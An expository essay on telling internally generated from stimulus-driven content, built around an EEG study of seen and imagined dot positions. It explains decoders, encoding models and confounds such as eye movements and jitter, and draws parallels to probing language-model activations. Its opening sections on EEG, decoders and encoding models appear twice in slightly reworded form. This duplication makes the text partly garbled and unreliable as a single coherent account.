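# Telling internally generated content from stimulus-driven content in AI activations: what EEG decoding of imagined positions can and cannot lend

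## Shown, generated and anticipated content, and how activity is decoded

Neural decoding means working out, from recorded brain activity, what a person is seeing, hearing or thinking about. AI researchers now do much the same with the internal activity of neural networks. In both fields, a decoder that recovers a piece of content gives the same output whether the content came from the input or was generated internally. For example, a person's brain can carry the information that a dot is at the upper left because the dot is on a screen or because the person is imagining it there. A language model can carry the same information because a user's message mentioned the dot or because the model is about to write about it.

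Neuroscientists distinguish stimulus-driven from internally generated representations. Robinson, Grootswagers and colleagues (2020) draw this contrast in *Overlapping neural representations for the position of visible and imagined objects*, a study that decoded the position of a dot that people first watched and then only imagined. Content is stimulus-driven if it is there because someone presented it as input, internally generated if the system produced it without being shown it, and anticipated if it concerns something the system expects but has not yet received or written. The source of a piece of content is which of these three categories it belongs to.

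In people, the ambiguity probably arises because imagination reuses the perceptual system. *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) compares three ways a brain could simulate, say, getting a couch through a door. It could keep a second copy of the whole perceptual system just for imagining, which would never confuse imagining with perceiving but would waste a lot of neurons. It could copy only the image of the couch, but the copy would lack the learned connections needed to work out what happens next. Or it could reuse the perceptual system itself, as brain imaging and single-cell recordings suggest it does. Reuse gives accurate simulations, but the same activity can then occur when someone sees the couch in the doorway and when they wonder whether it would fit. Psychologists call telling these apart reality monitoring.

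### EEG, decoders and encoding models

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at electrodes on the scalp. These voltages come mainly from postsynaptic potentials, the small electrical changes in a neuron when signals from other neurons reach it. A single potential is far too weak to register. Sharma and Krekelberg (2025) explain in *Predicting spiking activity from scalp EEG* that the signal comes mostly from pyramidal neurons, which stand side by side at right angles to the surface of the cortex, so their potentials add up when they occur together. EEG follows events at the scale of milliseconds but locates them poorly, with a spatial resolution of 10 to 20 millimetres according to the review *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity*. An analyst therefore can't pick out the neurons for "upper left" in an EEG recording. At each instant the analyst has a list of voltages,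 64 of them in Robinson and colleagues' case, and any information about position lies in the pattern across that list.

A decoder is a classifier that the analyst trains on such lists. Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016), in *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*, give the example of a person looking at blue circles and red squares. Each trial is a point in a space with one dimension per channel. Training finds a boundary with most of the circle trials on one side and most of the square trials on the other. The analyst then tests the boundary on trials left out of training, checking which side each falls on. A linear decoder has a flat boundary. It multiplies each voltage by a fixed weight, adds the products and a constant, and labels the trial "circle" or "square" depending on whether the total, w·x + b, is above or below zero.

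When two positions have equally many trials, a decoder that has learned nothing will get half of them right on average, so chance is 50%. If 70% of the trials had the dot on the left instead, a decoder could score 70% by always answering "left". Six positions make fifteen pairs, and the average over all fifteen still has a chance level of 50%, whereas a decoder that had to pick one position out of six would have a chance level of about 17%. Even an accuracy of 53%, if it holds up across participants, means that the voltages contain some information about position, which is usually all a neuroscientist wants to establish. Grootswagers and colleagues add that researchers generally do not interpret differences in accuracy between studies.

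Because EEG has millisecond resolution, the analyst can train a separate decoder for each moment after a stimulus appears and plot accuracy over time. In time generalisation, the analyst also tests each decoder on data from every other moment. If a decoder trained on data from 150 milliseconds after onset also succeeds at 300 milliseconds, the pattern it detects has lasted or come back.

An encoding model runs in the other direction, from the content to the activity. For positions on a circle, the analyst imagines a handful of "channels", each of which responds most to one position and less to its neighbours, and assumes that the voltage at every electrode is a weighted sum of the channel responses. Written for all trials at once, this is

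B = RW + noise,

where B holds the measurements, R the channel responses and W the weights. In the training data the positions are known, so R is known, and ordinary regression gives the weights: W = (RᵀR)⁻¹RᵀB. The analyst can then invert the model. Given new measurements and the fitted weights, one solves for R and gets a profile across the positions, ideally with its peak at the right one. The attraction is that a profile has a height, so one can ask how strongly the brain represents a position, where a single trial of a decoder gives only a right or a wrong answer.

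The height of the profile needs careful interpretation, though. *Inverted Encoding Models Reconstruct an Arbitrary Model Response, Not the Stimulus* (Gardner and Liu, 2019) shows that the equations determine the channel responses only up to an invertible linear transformation. Replacing the channel responses R with RP and the weights W with P⁻¹W, for any invertible matrix P, leaves the predicted measurements unchanged. In the paper's simulation, neurons with a single preferred orientation produced profiles with two peaks because the analyst had assumed two-peaked channels. The profile therefore doesn't directly show the neural code. Comparing two conditions using the same channels and weights is a more modest use, and I think it is defensible in most cases. But noise also changes the profile, so a flatter profile doesn't necessarily mean a weaker representation.

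## Shown, generated and anticipated content, and how activity is decoded

Neural decoding means inferring from recorded brain activity what a person is seeing, hearing or thinking about. AI researchers now do much the same with the internal activity of neural networks. In both fields, the decoded content may come from a stimulus or be generated internally. A person's brain can carry the information that a dot is at the upper left because the dot is on a screen or because the person is imagining it there. A language model can carry the same information because a user's message mentioned the dot or because the model is about to write about it. A decoder that recovers the dot's position gives the same answer in each case.

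In *Overlapping neural representations for the position of visible and imagined objects*, Robinson, Grootswagers and colleagues (2020) decoded the position of a dot that people first watched and then only imagined. They contrast stimulus-driven representations with internally generated ones. Content is stimulus-driven if it is there because someone presented it as input. It is internally generated if the system produced it without being given it, and anticipated if it concerns something the system expects but has not yet received or written. The source of a piece of content is either the input or the system itself.

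In people, the ambiguity probably comes from how imagination works. In *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) describe three ways a brain could simulate, say, getting a couch through a door. It could keep a complete second copy of the perceptual system just for imagining, which would prevent any confusion between imagining and perceiving but waste a lot of neurons. It could copy only the image of the couch, but the copy would lack the learned connections needed to simulate what happens next. Or it could reuse the perceptual system itself, as brain imaging and single-cell recordings suggest it does. Reuse makes simulations accurate, but it also means that similar activity can occur when someone sees the couch in the doorway and when they imagine whether it would fit. Psychologists call telling these apart reality monitoring.

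### EEG, decoders and encoding models

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at electrodes on the scalp. These voltages come mainly from postsynaptic potentials, the small electrical changes in a neuron when signals from other neurons reach it. A single potential is far too weak to register. *Predicting spiking activity from scalp EEG* (Sharma and Krekelberg, 2025) explains that the signal comes mostly from pyramidal neurons, which stand side by side at right angles to the surface of the cortex, so their potentials add up when they occur together. EEG follows events at the scale of milliseconds, but its spatial resolution is only 10 to 20 millimetres, according to the review *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity*. Nobody can therefore identify the neurons for "upper left" from an EEG recording. At each instant, an analyst has a list of voltages, 64 of them in Robinson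 and colleagues' case, and any information about position lies in the pattern across that list.

A decoder is a classifier that the analyst trains on such lists. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson, 2016) illustrates the idea with a person who looks at blue circles and red squares. Each trial is a point in a space with one dimension per channel. Training finds a boundary with most of the circle trials on one side and most of the square trials on the other. The analyst then checks which side trials left out of training fall on. In a linear decoder the boundary is flat. The classifier multiplies each voltage by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs "circle" or "square" depending on whether the total, w·x + b, is above or below zero.

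Chance is 50% for a pair of positions with equally many trials of each, because a decoder that has learned nothing will on average get half of them right, whatever rule it follows. Six positions make fifteen pairs, and the average over all fifteen still has a chance level of 50%, whereas a decoder that had to pick one position out of six would have a chance level of about 17%. The equal numbers matter because if 70% of the trials had the dot on the left, a decoder could score 70% by always answering "left". Even an accuracy of 53%, if it holds up across participants, means that the voltages contain some information about position, which is usually what a neuroscientist wants to establish. Grootswagers and colleagues add that researchers generally do not interpret differences in accuracy between studies.

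Because EEG is fast, the analyst can train a separate decoder for each moment after a stimulus appears and plot accuracy over time. Time generalisation also tests each decoder on data from every other moment. If a decoder trained on data from 150 milliseconds after onset also succeeds at 300 milliseconds, the pattern has lasted or come back.

An encoding model runs in the other direction, from the content to the activity. For positions on a circle, the analyst posits a handful of "channels", each of which responds most to one position and less to its neighbours, and assumes that the voltage at every electrode is a weighted sum of the channel responses. Written for all trials at once, this is

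B = RW + noise,

where B holds the measurements, R the channel responses and W the weights. In the training data the analyst knows the positions and therefore R, and ordinary regression gives an estimate of the weights, (RᵀR)⁻¹RᵀB. The analyst can then invert the model: given new measurements and the fitted weights, one solves for R and gets a profile across the positions, ideally with its peak at the right one. The attraction is that a profile has a height, so one can ask how strongly the brain represents a position.

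The height of the profile should be interpreted with care, though. Gardner and Liu (2019), in *Inverted Encoding Models Reconstruct an Arbitrary Model Response, Not the Stimulus*, show that the equations determine the channel responses only up to an invertible linear transformation. Replacing the channel responses R with RP and the weights W with P⁻¹W, for any invertible matrix P, leaves the predicted measurements unchanged. In their simulation, neurons with a single preferred orientation produced profiles with two peaks because the analyst had assumed two-peaked channels. The profile therefore does not directly show the neural code. Comparing two conditions with the same channels and weights is easier to defend, but noise also changes the profile, so a flatter profile does not necessarily mean a weaker representation.

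### Transformers and probes

A large language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer adds something to the vector at every token position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the step, slightly simplified, as

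h(layer n) = h(layer n − 1) + attention output + MLP output.

In a language model, attention brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP, a small network, works on each position separately. The running total h is the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and position are the activations that most probing studies use. They correspond to the 64 voltages, but a researcher with access to the model can record them all exactly and repeat a run as often as needed.

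After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then picks one, often by a weighted random draw, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) distinguishes the deterministic computation inside the network from the choice of token, which is the only step that involves chance. Before a random draw, the activations can therefore carry information about which tokens are likely, but not about which one will be drawn. Once drawn, the token becomes part of the input, with the same numerical identifier it would have if a user had typed it.

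A linear probe is a linear decoder for activations, computing the same weighted sum as before with h in place of the voltages. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites Alain and Bengio as an early influential example. In 2017 they trained linear classifiers on the intermediate layers of networks to measure how much task-relevant information each layer made available. Barez and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows that information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Researchers also need controls, such as random labels, because a flexible probe can learn a task by itself. A probe's failure is weak evidence that information is absent, because the probe may be too simple to recover it. The same survey describes a non-linear probe that recovered the syntax of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages.

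Encoding models are also used to study AI activations. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the speech model wav2vec2 that decoded the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. Comparing these scores does not show which property shapes the activations more, because they come from different tasks with different numbers of possible answers. So the researchers borrowed an idea from brain encoding in neuroscience. They reversed the regression to predict the activations from a set of known features, then measured how much worse the prediction became when they left one feature out.

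### What counts as internally generated in an AI model

The phrase "internally generated" has a reasonably clear meaning when a person imagines a dot. In AI models it covers several situations, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to another.

Anticipated tokens are the most basic kind, since a language model predicts the next token at every position. Some of its activity may also concern text much further ahead. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that when a prompt leaves the topic open, post-trained models (those further trained as assistants) have largely settled on a topic before they write the first token.

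A model takes the text it has written back in as input, so that text is internally generated by origin but stimulus-driven by the route it takes into the network. Researchers call such text on-policy. The natural comparison is a prefill, text that somebody else has placed in the model's turn as though the model had written it. Surprise, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, could distinguish the two. A token with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.7, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6. A model's own samples will tend to have low surprise, but so will any text that is easy to predict.

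A researcher can also tell a model to imagine something, for instance to think about a lighthouse while it copies out an unrelated sentence. But the word "lighthouse" is then in the prompt, so a probe that finds lighthouse activity may only be detecting the instruction. A cleaner design would have the model work out what to imagine from a rule, the way Robinson and colleagues' participants continued a sequence of positions after the dot had disappeared.

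In concept injection, the experimenter adds content directly to a model's activations, bypassing the input. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, used it on models that take both images and text. To get a direction for "dog", they recorded the activations for the request "Tell me about dog", subtracted the average for 50 unrelated words, and scaled the result to length one. They then added that direction to the residual stream while the model was answering, typically at 20% of the length of the activation already there. The injected content is a stand-in for a thought, since the model didn't generate it, but the experimenter knows exactly what was added and where.

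World models are networks that predict how an environment will change, such as what a robot's camera will record after the arm moves. A world model can compute its state from a new observation, or from the previous state and the planned action alone, which it can do for many steps without new observations. If both kinds of state have the same format, one decoder could be applied to both, and the program's log would show how each state was computed.

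### Reading content and reading source

Cross-decoding is the usual test of whether the same content can be read in two conditions, such as seeing and imagining. *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) explains it with the example of a decoder that is trained on brain activity from people who see apples and bananas, then tested on activity from people who only touch them. If the decoder succeeds, the two conditions share a pattern. Decoding within each condition is weaker evidence. In a study of the game rock, paper, scissors, a decoder could tell the three gestures apart in one brain region when people made them, and also when people watched them, but a decoder trained on one condition failed on the other. The region apparently had a separate code for each. For seeing and imagining, by contrast, Kaplan and colleagues list several successes, including a decoder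 that was trained on people seeing the letters X and O and could then tell the letters apart when people imagined them.

Cross-decoding does not reveal the source of the content, meaning whether it was shown or imagined. A decoder that works equally well on seen and imagined dots returns "upper left" for both, so the better it transfers, the less its output reveals about the source. To decode the source, a researcher has to train on the labels "shown" and "imagined", with the same contents in both groups. The decoder can then use almost any difference between the conditions. A screen with a dot on it produces a visual response that a blank screen does not, and in a chat the markers around each turn indicate who is supposed to have written it. A source decoder that relies on such cues can score very well without detecting anything about imagination or authorship.

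Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues show that a model can identify content correctly but get its source wrong. They asked each model to name what it saw, to say whether anyone had injected a thought, and to name the thought. Gemma-3-27B, the best of the six models, named the injected concept correctly and kept it out of its description of a blank grey image in 35% of trials. With an unrelated object in the image, this fell to 3%. When they injected "pizza" at the positions that carry the image, the model described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra. Under one wording of the prompt, the model also reported injected thoughts when there had been none, such as "loyalty" for a picture of a dog. That report was wrong about the injection, although loyalty was not in the picture either. These results are based on the models' own reports, and a probe might find a trace of the source in the activations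 even when the report is wrong.

There are three views on whether the EEG method would transfer to AI models, each drawing on work that mostly addressed other questions. The first is that it does transfer, and that decoders and encoding models can separate what a model was shown from what it generates or anticipates by differences in when and how strongly the content appears. The second is that a model carries a signal of its own authorship, separate from the content, and that researchers should look for that signal directly. The third is that a sampled token comes back as ordinary input with no mark of its origin, so a model, or anyone probing it, can only infer the source from the text.

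## The EEG experiment on seen and imagined positions

When a car passes behind a lorry, most people can keep track of roughly where it is. Robinson and colleagues wanted to know how the brain does this. It might fill in the hidden object with the kind of activity the object would cause if it were visible, or it might use a more abstract tracking process that combines what the eyes last saw with how the object was moving. If the brain fills objects in, a decoder trained on seen positions should also work on imagined ones. It did, but only weakly, and the seen and imagined conditions differed in timing and strength. A researcher would hope to find those differences again in an AI model.

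### The task

Twenty adults looked at a cross in the middle of a screen. Six empty circles, spaced evenly around the cross, marked the possible positions of a black dot. The dot appeared in one position at a time, 4 degrees of visual angle from the cross, or about two thumb-widths at arm's length. A short tone accompanied every dot. The researchers dropped four participants whose signal at the two electrodes nearest the eyes varied too much, leaving 16 for the analysis.

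The experiment used two kinds of sequence. In the "pattern estimator" sequences, the dot jumped between the six positions in random order, appearing for 100 milliseconds at a time with a 200-millisecond gap before the next dot. Participants only had to watch, and each person saw 960 dots in these sequences.

In the tracking task, the dot moved one step clockwise or counterclockwise every 600 milliseconds. After four to six steps it disappeared, but the tones went on for another four to six steps, and participants imagined the dot continuing around the circle in time with them. After a blank second, a dot appeared, and they pressed a key to indicate whether it was in the right place, one step behind or one step ahead. Participants averaged over 80% correct, compared with 33% for guessing. They could have answered correctly by counting the tones and working out the position at the end, so the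 key presses alone don't show that they imagined the dot moving. Each participant contributed more than 1,400 visible steps and about as many imagined ones.

### Why the training sequences were random

The researchers trained all the main decoders on the random sequences and tested them on the tracking task. If they had trained on clockwise sequences from the tracking task instead, position 3 would always have come after position 2 and before position 4. The EEG at position 3 might then have contained some of the response to position 2, and perhaps some preparation for position 4. A decoder would have learned the whole mixture as "position 3" and could have succeeded without detecting any response to position 3.

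This problem arose in a supplementary analysis, where Robinson and colleagues trained and tested decoders within the tracking task. Accuracy was above chance at every moment, including before the dot or tone. They concluded that the analysis could not support strong claims, because the previous and next positions were mixed in with the current one.

In the random sequences, any of the six positions can come before or after any dot. Earlier and upcoming dots therefore don't help a decoder tell position 3 from position 5, and only the response to the dot itself varies consistently with the label. Randomising also makes it possible to train on late activity. The next dot appears after 300 milliseconds, so later recordings also contain responses to other dots, but because the positions are random, those responses add noise without systematic error.

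Training the decoder on randomly presented dots keeps prediction out of the patterns it learns, but brain activity in the tracking task still strongly reflects prediction. The experiment was designed this way so that the researchers could look for patterns evoked by unpredictable dots in people who knew exactly what was coming.

### Decoding at matched times

The simplest analysis trains and tests the decoder at the same delay. For example, a decoder trained on data from 100 milliseconds after a random dot is tested on data from 100 milliseconds after a tracked dot or, for imagined positions, after the tone.

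In the random sequences, position became decodable about 68 milliseconds after the dot appeared, and decoding accuracy peaked at 150 milliseconds. The timing was almost the same for visible dots in the tracking task, at about 76 and 152 milliseconds. For imagined positions, accuracy did not rise above chance until about 152 milliseconds and then formed a low, broad peak, with large differences between participants.

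In both conditions, the decoders distinguished two positions more easily when they were further apart. They could hardly distinguish neighbouring imagined positions. Robinson and colleagues take this to mean that the brain's representations of imagined positions are more spread out in space than those of seen positions. This would be expected if they arise in higher visual areas, where each neuron responds to a larger part of the visual field.

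The starting times are based on Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if decoding is above chance with how probable they are if it is at chance. A factor above 3 counted as evidence for decoding, and a factor above 10 as stronger evidence. The "start" is roughly when the evidence crosses such a threshold, and a weak signal will cross it later than a strong one even if both begin together. Some of the gap between 76 and 152 milliseconds could therefore reflect a difference in signal strength rather than timing. With only the 28 electrodes at the back of the head, imagined positions were decodable from about 136 to 244 milliseconds, so the starting time also depends somewhat on the choice of electrodes.

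### How imagery can look both late and early

In the matched analysis, imagery appears to lag behind perception, while the paper's abstract describes imagined positions as detectable earlier than seen ones. Both descriptions are correct, and they differ because of what the matched analysis can detect.

Even if someone already has the next position clearly in mind when the tone sounds (0 milliseconds), the matched analysis can't detect it at that moment. It uses a decoder trained on the EEG at 0 milliseconds after a random dot appeared. The dot had not yet affected the EEG, so the decoder learned nothing about position and performs at chance. The same is true of every decoder trained in roughly the first 70 milliseconds.

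Time generalisation removes this restriction by testing each decoder at every moment. With one sample every 4 milliseconds and 1.2 seconds of data around each dot or tone, there are about 90,000 combinations of training and testing time. King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, explain how to read the resulting map, which plots training time vertically and testing time horizontally. If the brain goes through a series of brief stages, each decoder works only near the moment it was trained on, and the successes form a narrow diagonal. If one pattern persists, the successes fill a square. If one condition runs through the same stages faster than the other, the successes move off the diagonal.

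*Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing*, a recent study of seen objects, found two peaks in decoding, around 120 and 200 milliseconds. Decoders trained at one peak did not work at the other, so the two peaks probably come from different patterns of activity. There was some evidence that the first peak's pattern returned between 350 and 500 milliseconds.

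For visible dots in the tracking task, Robinson and colleagues found most of the successes along the diagonal. The best combination was training and testing at about 150 milliseconds, and this peak barely moved when they resampled the participants 1,000 times. For imagined positions, the peak came from training at more than 300 milliseconds and testing at about 0 milliseconds, the moment of the tone. The table shows how this fits with the matched analysis.

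| Decoder trained on seen dots at | Tested on imagined positions at | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 ms | 0 ms | Chance, since the training data contain no position information yet |
| 152 ms | 152 ms | About the earliest success at matched times |
| 140–160 ms | All times | Accuracy highest before the tone |
| All times | All times | Peak with training after 300 ms and testing near 0 ms |

"Late" and "early" are measured from different events. Training time is counted from the appearance of a real dot, and testing time from the tone. Imagery resembles late stages of perception, but the imagined position is present early in testing time, often before the tone. The matched analysis uses equal training and testing times, so it detects imagery only where the late-type pattern is still present some time after the tone.

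Robinson and colleagues also found that decoders trained on the earliest responses to a dot did not transfer to imagined positions. Transfer to visible dots began with patterns from about 76 milliseconds after the dot appeared, but transfer to imagined positions needed patterns from about 120 milliseconds or later. They conclude that representations of imagined positions do not start in the first stages of visual processing and probably come from higher areas, perhaps through feedback.

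The early timing, though, probably reflects predictability more than imagery. Participants had 600 milliseconds' notice of each position. The visible dots in the tracking task were just as predictable, and some decoding of their positions was also above chance before they appeared. Decoding was stronger for imagined positions before the tone and for visible positions after it, so the conditions do differ. But early decoding alone doesn't identify imagery, since people also anticipate things they are about to see.

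Decoding before the tone could also come from leftover brain activity for the previous position, which was one step away. Nearby positions produce similar patterns, so this activity would tend to push a decoder choosing between two opposite positions towards the correct one. Random training sequences can't prevent this, because the leftover activity is in the test data. The encoding model provides some evidence on which way the activity leans.

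### How strongly the brain represented each position

Robinson and colleagues added the encoding model as an exploratory analysis after reviewers' comments. The model had six channels, each responding most to one of the six positions. They fitted it to the random sequences, then inverted it to estimate the channel responses at each moment for visible and imagined steps. They rotated every response profile so that the correct position was at 0°, and flipped them as needed so that +60° was always the next position and −60° the previous one.

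For each participant, condition and moment, they fitted a smooth curve to the average profile:

y(x) = A exp(k(cos(x − m) − 1)) + B

Here x is the angle of a channel relative to the correct position, and y(x) is the curve's response for that channel. The curve peaks at angle m, so m = 0 means the profile points at the correct position. The baseline B shifts the whole curve up or down, and the concentration k sets how narrow the hump is. A is the amplitude. At the peak, where x = m, the exponential equals 1 and the curve reaches A + B.

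This made-up example compares how the formula behaves at amplitudes of 0.2 and 0.05, with k = 1, m = 0 and B = 0.1.

| Channel | Response if A = 0.2 | Response if A = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° (correct position) | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| ±60° | 0.221 | 0.130 |
| ±120° | 0.145 | 0.111 |
| 180° (opposite position) | 0.127 | 0.107 |

Both profiles point to the correct position, but the second is much flatter, so noise of around 0.02, which would hardly affect the first profile, could easily reorder the channels in the second.

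The fitted amplitude was reliably above zero in both conditions. From about 100 to 276 milliseconds, it was higher for visible positions than for imagined ones. This difference is the basis for the paper's claim that the brain represents imagined positions more weakly.

From about 300 milliseconds after the dot or tone, there was some evidence in both conditions that the fitted peak m shifted towards the next position. In the example with A = 0.2, a shift to m = 20° would give the next position a response of 0.26 and the previous one 0.19. Leftover activity from the previous position would have shifted m the other way. A shift towards the next position by halfway to the next tone therefore supports anticipation as at least part of the explanation for the early decoding.

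Gardner and Liu's objection applies less strongly to the difference in amplitude, because both conditions share the same channels and weights. Sprague, Adam and colleagues (2018) defend this sort of comparison in *Inverted Encoding Models Assay Population-Level Stimulus Representations, Not Single-Unit Neural Tuning*. They argue that the method can't reveal how individual neurons are tuned, but that researchers can use it to compare representations in whole populations of neurons across task conditions.

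Another problem, more specific to this study, is that a change in A can partly offset a change in k. The difference between the top and bottom of the curve is A(1 − exp(−2k)), which comes to 0.043 both for A = 0.05 with k = 1 and for A = 0.2 with k = 0.12. A flat profile can therefore produce a small A with a moderate k, or a larger A with a tiny k, and with only six channels and some noise, the fit may not separate the two well. Comparing the heights of the raw profiles would be a useful check on the fitted values.

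The bigger problem is that the encoding model was trained and applied at matched times, whereas time generalisation had shown that imagined positions resemble perception best when the times differ. From 100 to 276 milliseconds, the model tested for fairly early perceptual patterns after the imagined position's resemblance to perception had already peaked. An imagined position could have a low amplitude in this window because it is weak, because its timing is different, or both. Timing and strength are thus less independent than they look, and treating them as two separate clues to the source of some content probably counts part of the evidence twice.

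### Where the labels "seen" and "imagined" came from

Each decoder in this study chose between two positions, and none returned "seen" or "imagined". The researchers knew which tones had come with a dot because their program had drawn the dots, and they used that knowledge to sort the trials before comparing the averages.

The reverse inference, from a second of unlabelled EEG to whether the person saw or imagined the dot, would be much harder. An analyst would need to know when the tone sounded to judge whether a response came early. One trial would not be enough either. The published curves average over more than a thousand steps per person and then over 16 people, and the imagined curves vary a lot from person to person. Even a clean, weak response would be ambiguous, because a barely visible dot might also give a low amplitude. The experiment included no faint dots, so these data can't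 show whether the response to one would look like the response to an imagined dot.

A decoder trained directly on the labels "seen" and "imagined" could use more than the visual response to the dot. The imagined steps always came after the visible ones in each sequence, so anything that changes over a sequence, such as fatigue or expectation of the final question, would also separate the two groups.

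### Attention

The instructions asked participants to move their attention to each imagined position. Attention alone can produce decodable activity, and Robinson and colleagues cite work in which a decoder recovered the attended location before any stimulus appeared. A dot that suddenly appears on an otherwise unchanging screen also attracts attention, even when people are only watching. So the pattern shared by the random dots and the imagined dots could come from attention to a location, such as the upper left, without any mental image of a dot.

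The researchers reply that the two tasks made different demands on attention, since the random sequences gave participants no reason to attend to position. They add that other studies found overlap between imagery and perception in tasks that are unlikely to depend on spatial attention. From this they infer that perceptual processes account for a considerable part of the overlap here, but they accept that their data don't rule attention out. They suggest reducing attention during the training sequences, or using cues that are sometimes wrong about where the dot will appear.

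The empty circles make the objection somewhat stronger because they stayed on the screen throughout. A participant who attended to the upper left was attending to a real circle there. Attention can boost the response to a visible object, so part of the "imagined" signal could be a boosted response to that circle.

This matters a lot for whether people form a picture-like image of the dot, but less for whether a decoder can read information that the person supplied. All six circles looked alike and the tone was always the same, so nothing presented at that moment indicated the correct position. The participant had to work out the position from the earlier steps, and the decoders recovered it.

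### Eye movements

People find it hard to keep their eyes still, and their gaze tends to drift towards whatever they have in mind. In *Eye movements explain decodability during perception and cued attention in MEG*, Quax, Dijkstra and colleagues measured how much this can distort decoding. MEG (magnetoencephalography) is similar to EEG but records magnetic fields. Participants remembered striped patterns at four locations while fixating on the centre, so chance accuracy was 25%. After a cue indicated which location to recall, with nothing displayed there, decoding the location from MEG signals was up to 29.1% accurate, while decoding it from eye-tracking data was 41.0% accurate.

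Some participants in that study ignored the instructions and made large eye movements. But the researchers could still tell the location from the eye-tracking data when they included only people who fixated properly, with an average eye movement of about 0.6 degrees. *Linking Cognitive Integrity to Working Memory Dynamics in the Aging Human Brain* likewise reports that classifiers could recover a remembered location from gaze direction during a one-second delay, although participants were told to fixate.

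*Eye Movement-Related Confounds in Neural Decoding of Visual Working Memory Representations* (Mostert, Albers and colleagues, 2018) shows how badly eye movements can confound decoding. Participants held a striped pattern in mind, or rotated it mentally, for eight seconds. A decoder trained within the task recovered the remembered orientation throughout the delay, with about 37% accuracy against a chance level of 33%. This could have been taken for a lasting memory signal, but decoding from gaze position alone gave a very similar result, even though the average gaze shift was only 0.23 degrees. When the researchers instead trained the decoder on separate blocks in which people passively viewed the patterns, it recovered the orientation for only about a second.

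Robinson and colleagues excluded the four participants with the noisiest signals near the eyes. This helps against large eye movements, but Quax and colleagues found that electrodes near the eyes miss many of the small ones. Robinson and colleagues also got similar results using only electrodes at the back of the head, and found little evidence of imagined positions in the frontal electrodes. This makes direct electrical interference from the eyes less likely, but it doesn't rule out indirect effects, because when the eyes move, the image on the retina moves too and the visual cortex responds. Quax and colleagues found information shared with eye movements in the sensors at the back of the head as well.

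As another precaution, the sequences ran both clockwise and counterclockwise, so participants reached a given position from opposite sides, through different movements. But if someone's gaze drifted a little from the cross towards the imagined position, it would end up in the same place either way.

The best protection against eye-movement confounds is to train the decoder on a separate set of passive sequences, as both MEG papers recommend. An eye movement in the tracking task can only help the decoder if the training data contain a matching pattern. Thielen, van Lier and van Gerven (2018), in *No evidence for confounding orientation-dependent fixational eye movements under baseline conditions*, found that eye movements during passive viewing carried no detectable information about the orientation of striped patterns. But a dot that flashes up to one side is more likely to draw the eyes.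 The random order stops people from anticipating where the dot will appear, but any twitch of the eyes towards it afterwards will still depend on its position.

Eye movements probably don't explain the basic finding. Quax and colleagues found that eye movements began to account for MEG decoding at around 150 to 200 milliseconds after a stimulus. Decoders trained on the random dots at 140 to 160 milliseconds, mostly before that, still detected imagined positions. Eye movements are a more serious concern for the peak, which depends on training data from after 300 milliseconds, when the eyes have had time to react. Repeating the experiment with an eye tracker would show how much of the late-type pattern remains once eye movements are accounted for.

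### Variable timing

A dot on a screen appears at the same moment on every trial, but the moment when people imagine it varies. Averaging over trials therefore makes the imagined signal look weaker and more drawn out than it is. If the brain represented an imagined position at full strength, but on only one trial in four at any given moment, the average amplitude at that moment would be a quarter of the true one. In the made-up example above, 0.2 would become 0.05.

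Robinson and colleagues accept that variable timing, or jitter, probably contributes to their small effects. They used the tones to reduce it and many trials to compensate for it. But they argue that jitter can't explain the shape of the time-generalisation map. In a simulation by King and Dehaene, jitter blurred the map in both directions, but the training and test data both came from the same jittered activity. In their own experiment, the training data come from real dots with exact timing, so jitter in the imagined trials should spread the results along the testing axis only. Yet the imagined positions also matched a wide range of *training* times, from about 120 to 750 milliseconds.

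This reply works for some of the findings, but not for the position of the peak. Jitter centred on the tone would blur the diagonal equally to both sides. It would not move the peak to a training time of over 300 milliseconds and a testing time of zero, so the imagined patterns occur earlier relative to the tone than the matching patterns do relative to a seen dot.

It works less well for a further claim in the paper, that imagery activates several stages of perception at the same time. A participant might always run through the stages in order, with the pattern from 150 milliseconds followed 200 milliseconds later by the pattern from 350 milliseconds, but start at a different moment on each trial. The tone would then coincide with the 150-millisecond pattern on some trials and the 350-millisecond pattern on others. Averaged over trials, decoding would succeed for both patterns at the moment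 of the tone, although they never occurred together. The varying start times would blur the diagonal along one axis into a thick band that covers many training times at any one testing time. To distinguish simultaneous stages from a sequence with a variable start, researchers would have to estimate when the imagery began on each trial, which is difficult with a signal that only just rises above chance after more than a thousand repetitions.

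## How reliably timing and strength identify imagery in the brain

Robinson and colleagues' participants imagined a simple stimulus, a dot moving around a circle in time with a tone. In other experiments, people imagined faces, bridges, apples or their own friends, and imagery usually came late. The difference in strength has appeared more consistently than the difference in timing, although recordings from single neurons have made it less clear what is weak about an imagined object.

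### Imagery after a cue

Dijkstra, Mostert and colleagues (2018), in *Differential temporal dynamics during visual imagery and perception*, recorded MEG from 25 people who saw two pictures of faces or houses, one after the other. A cue then told them which of the two to imagine, and they had 3.5 seconds to do it. On a few trials they had to pick the imagined picture out of four, and they were right 90% of the time.

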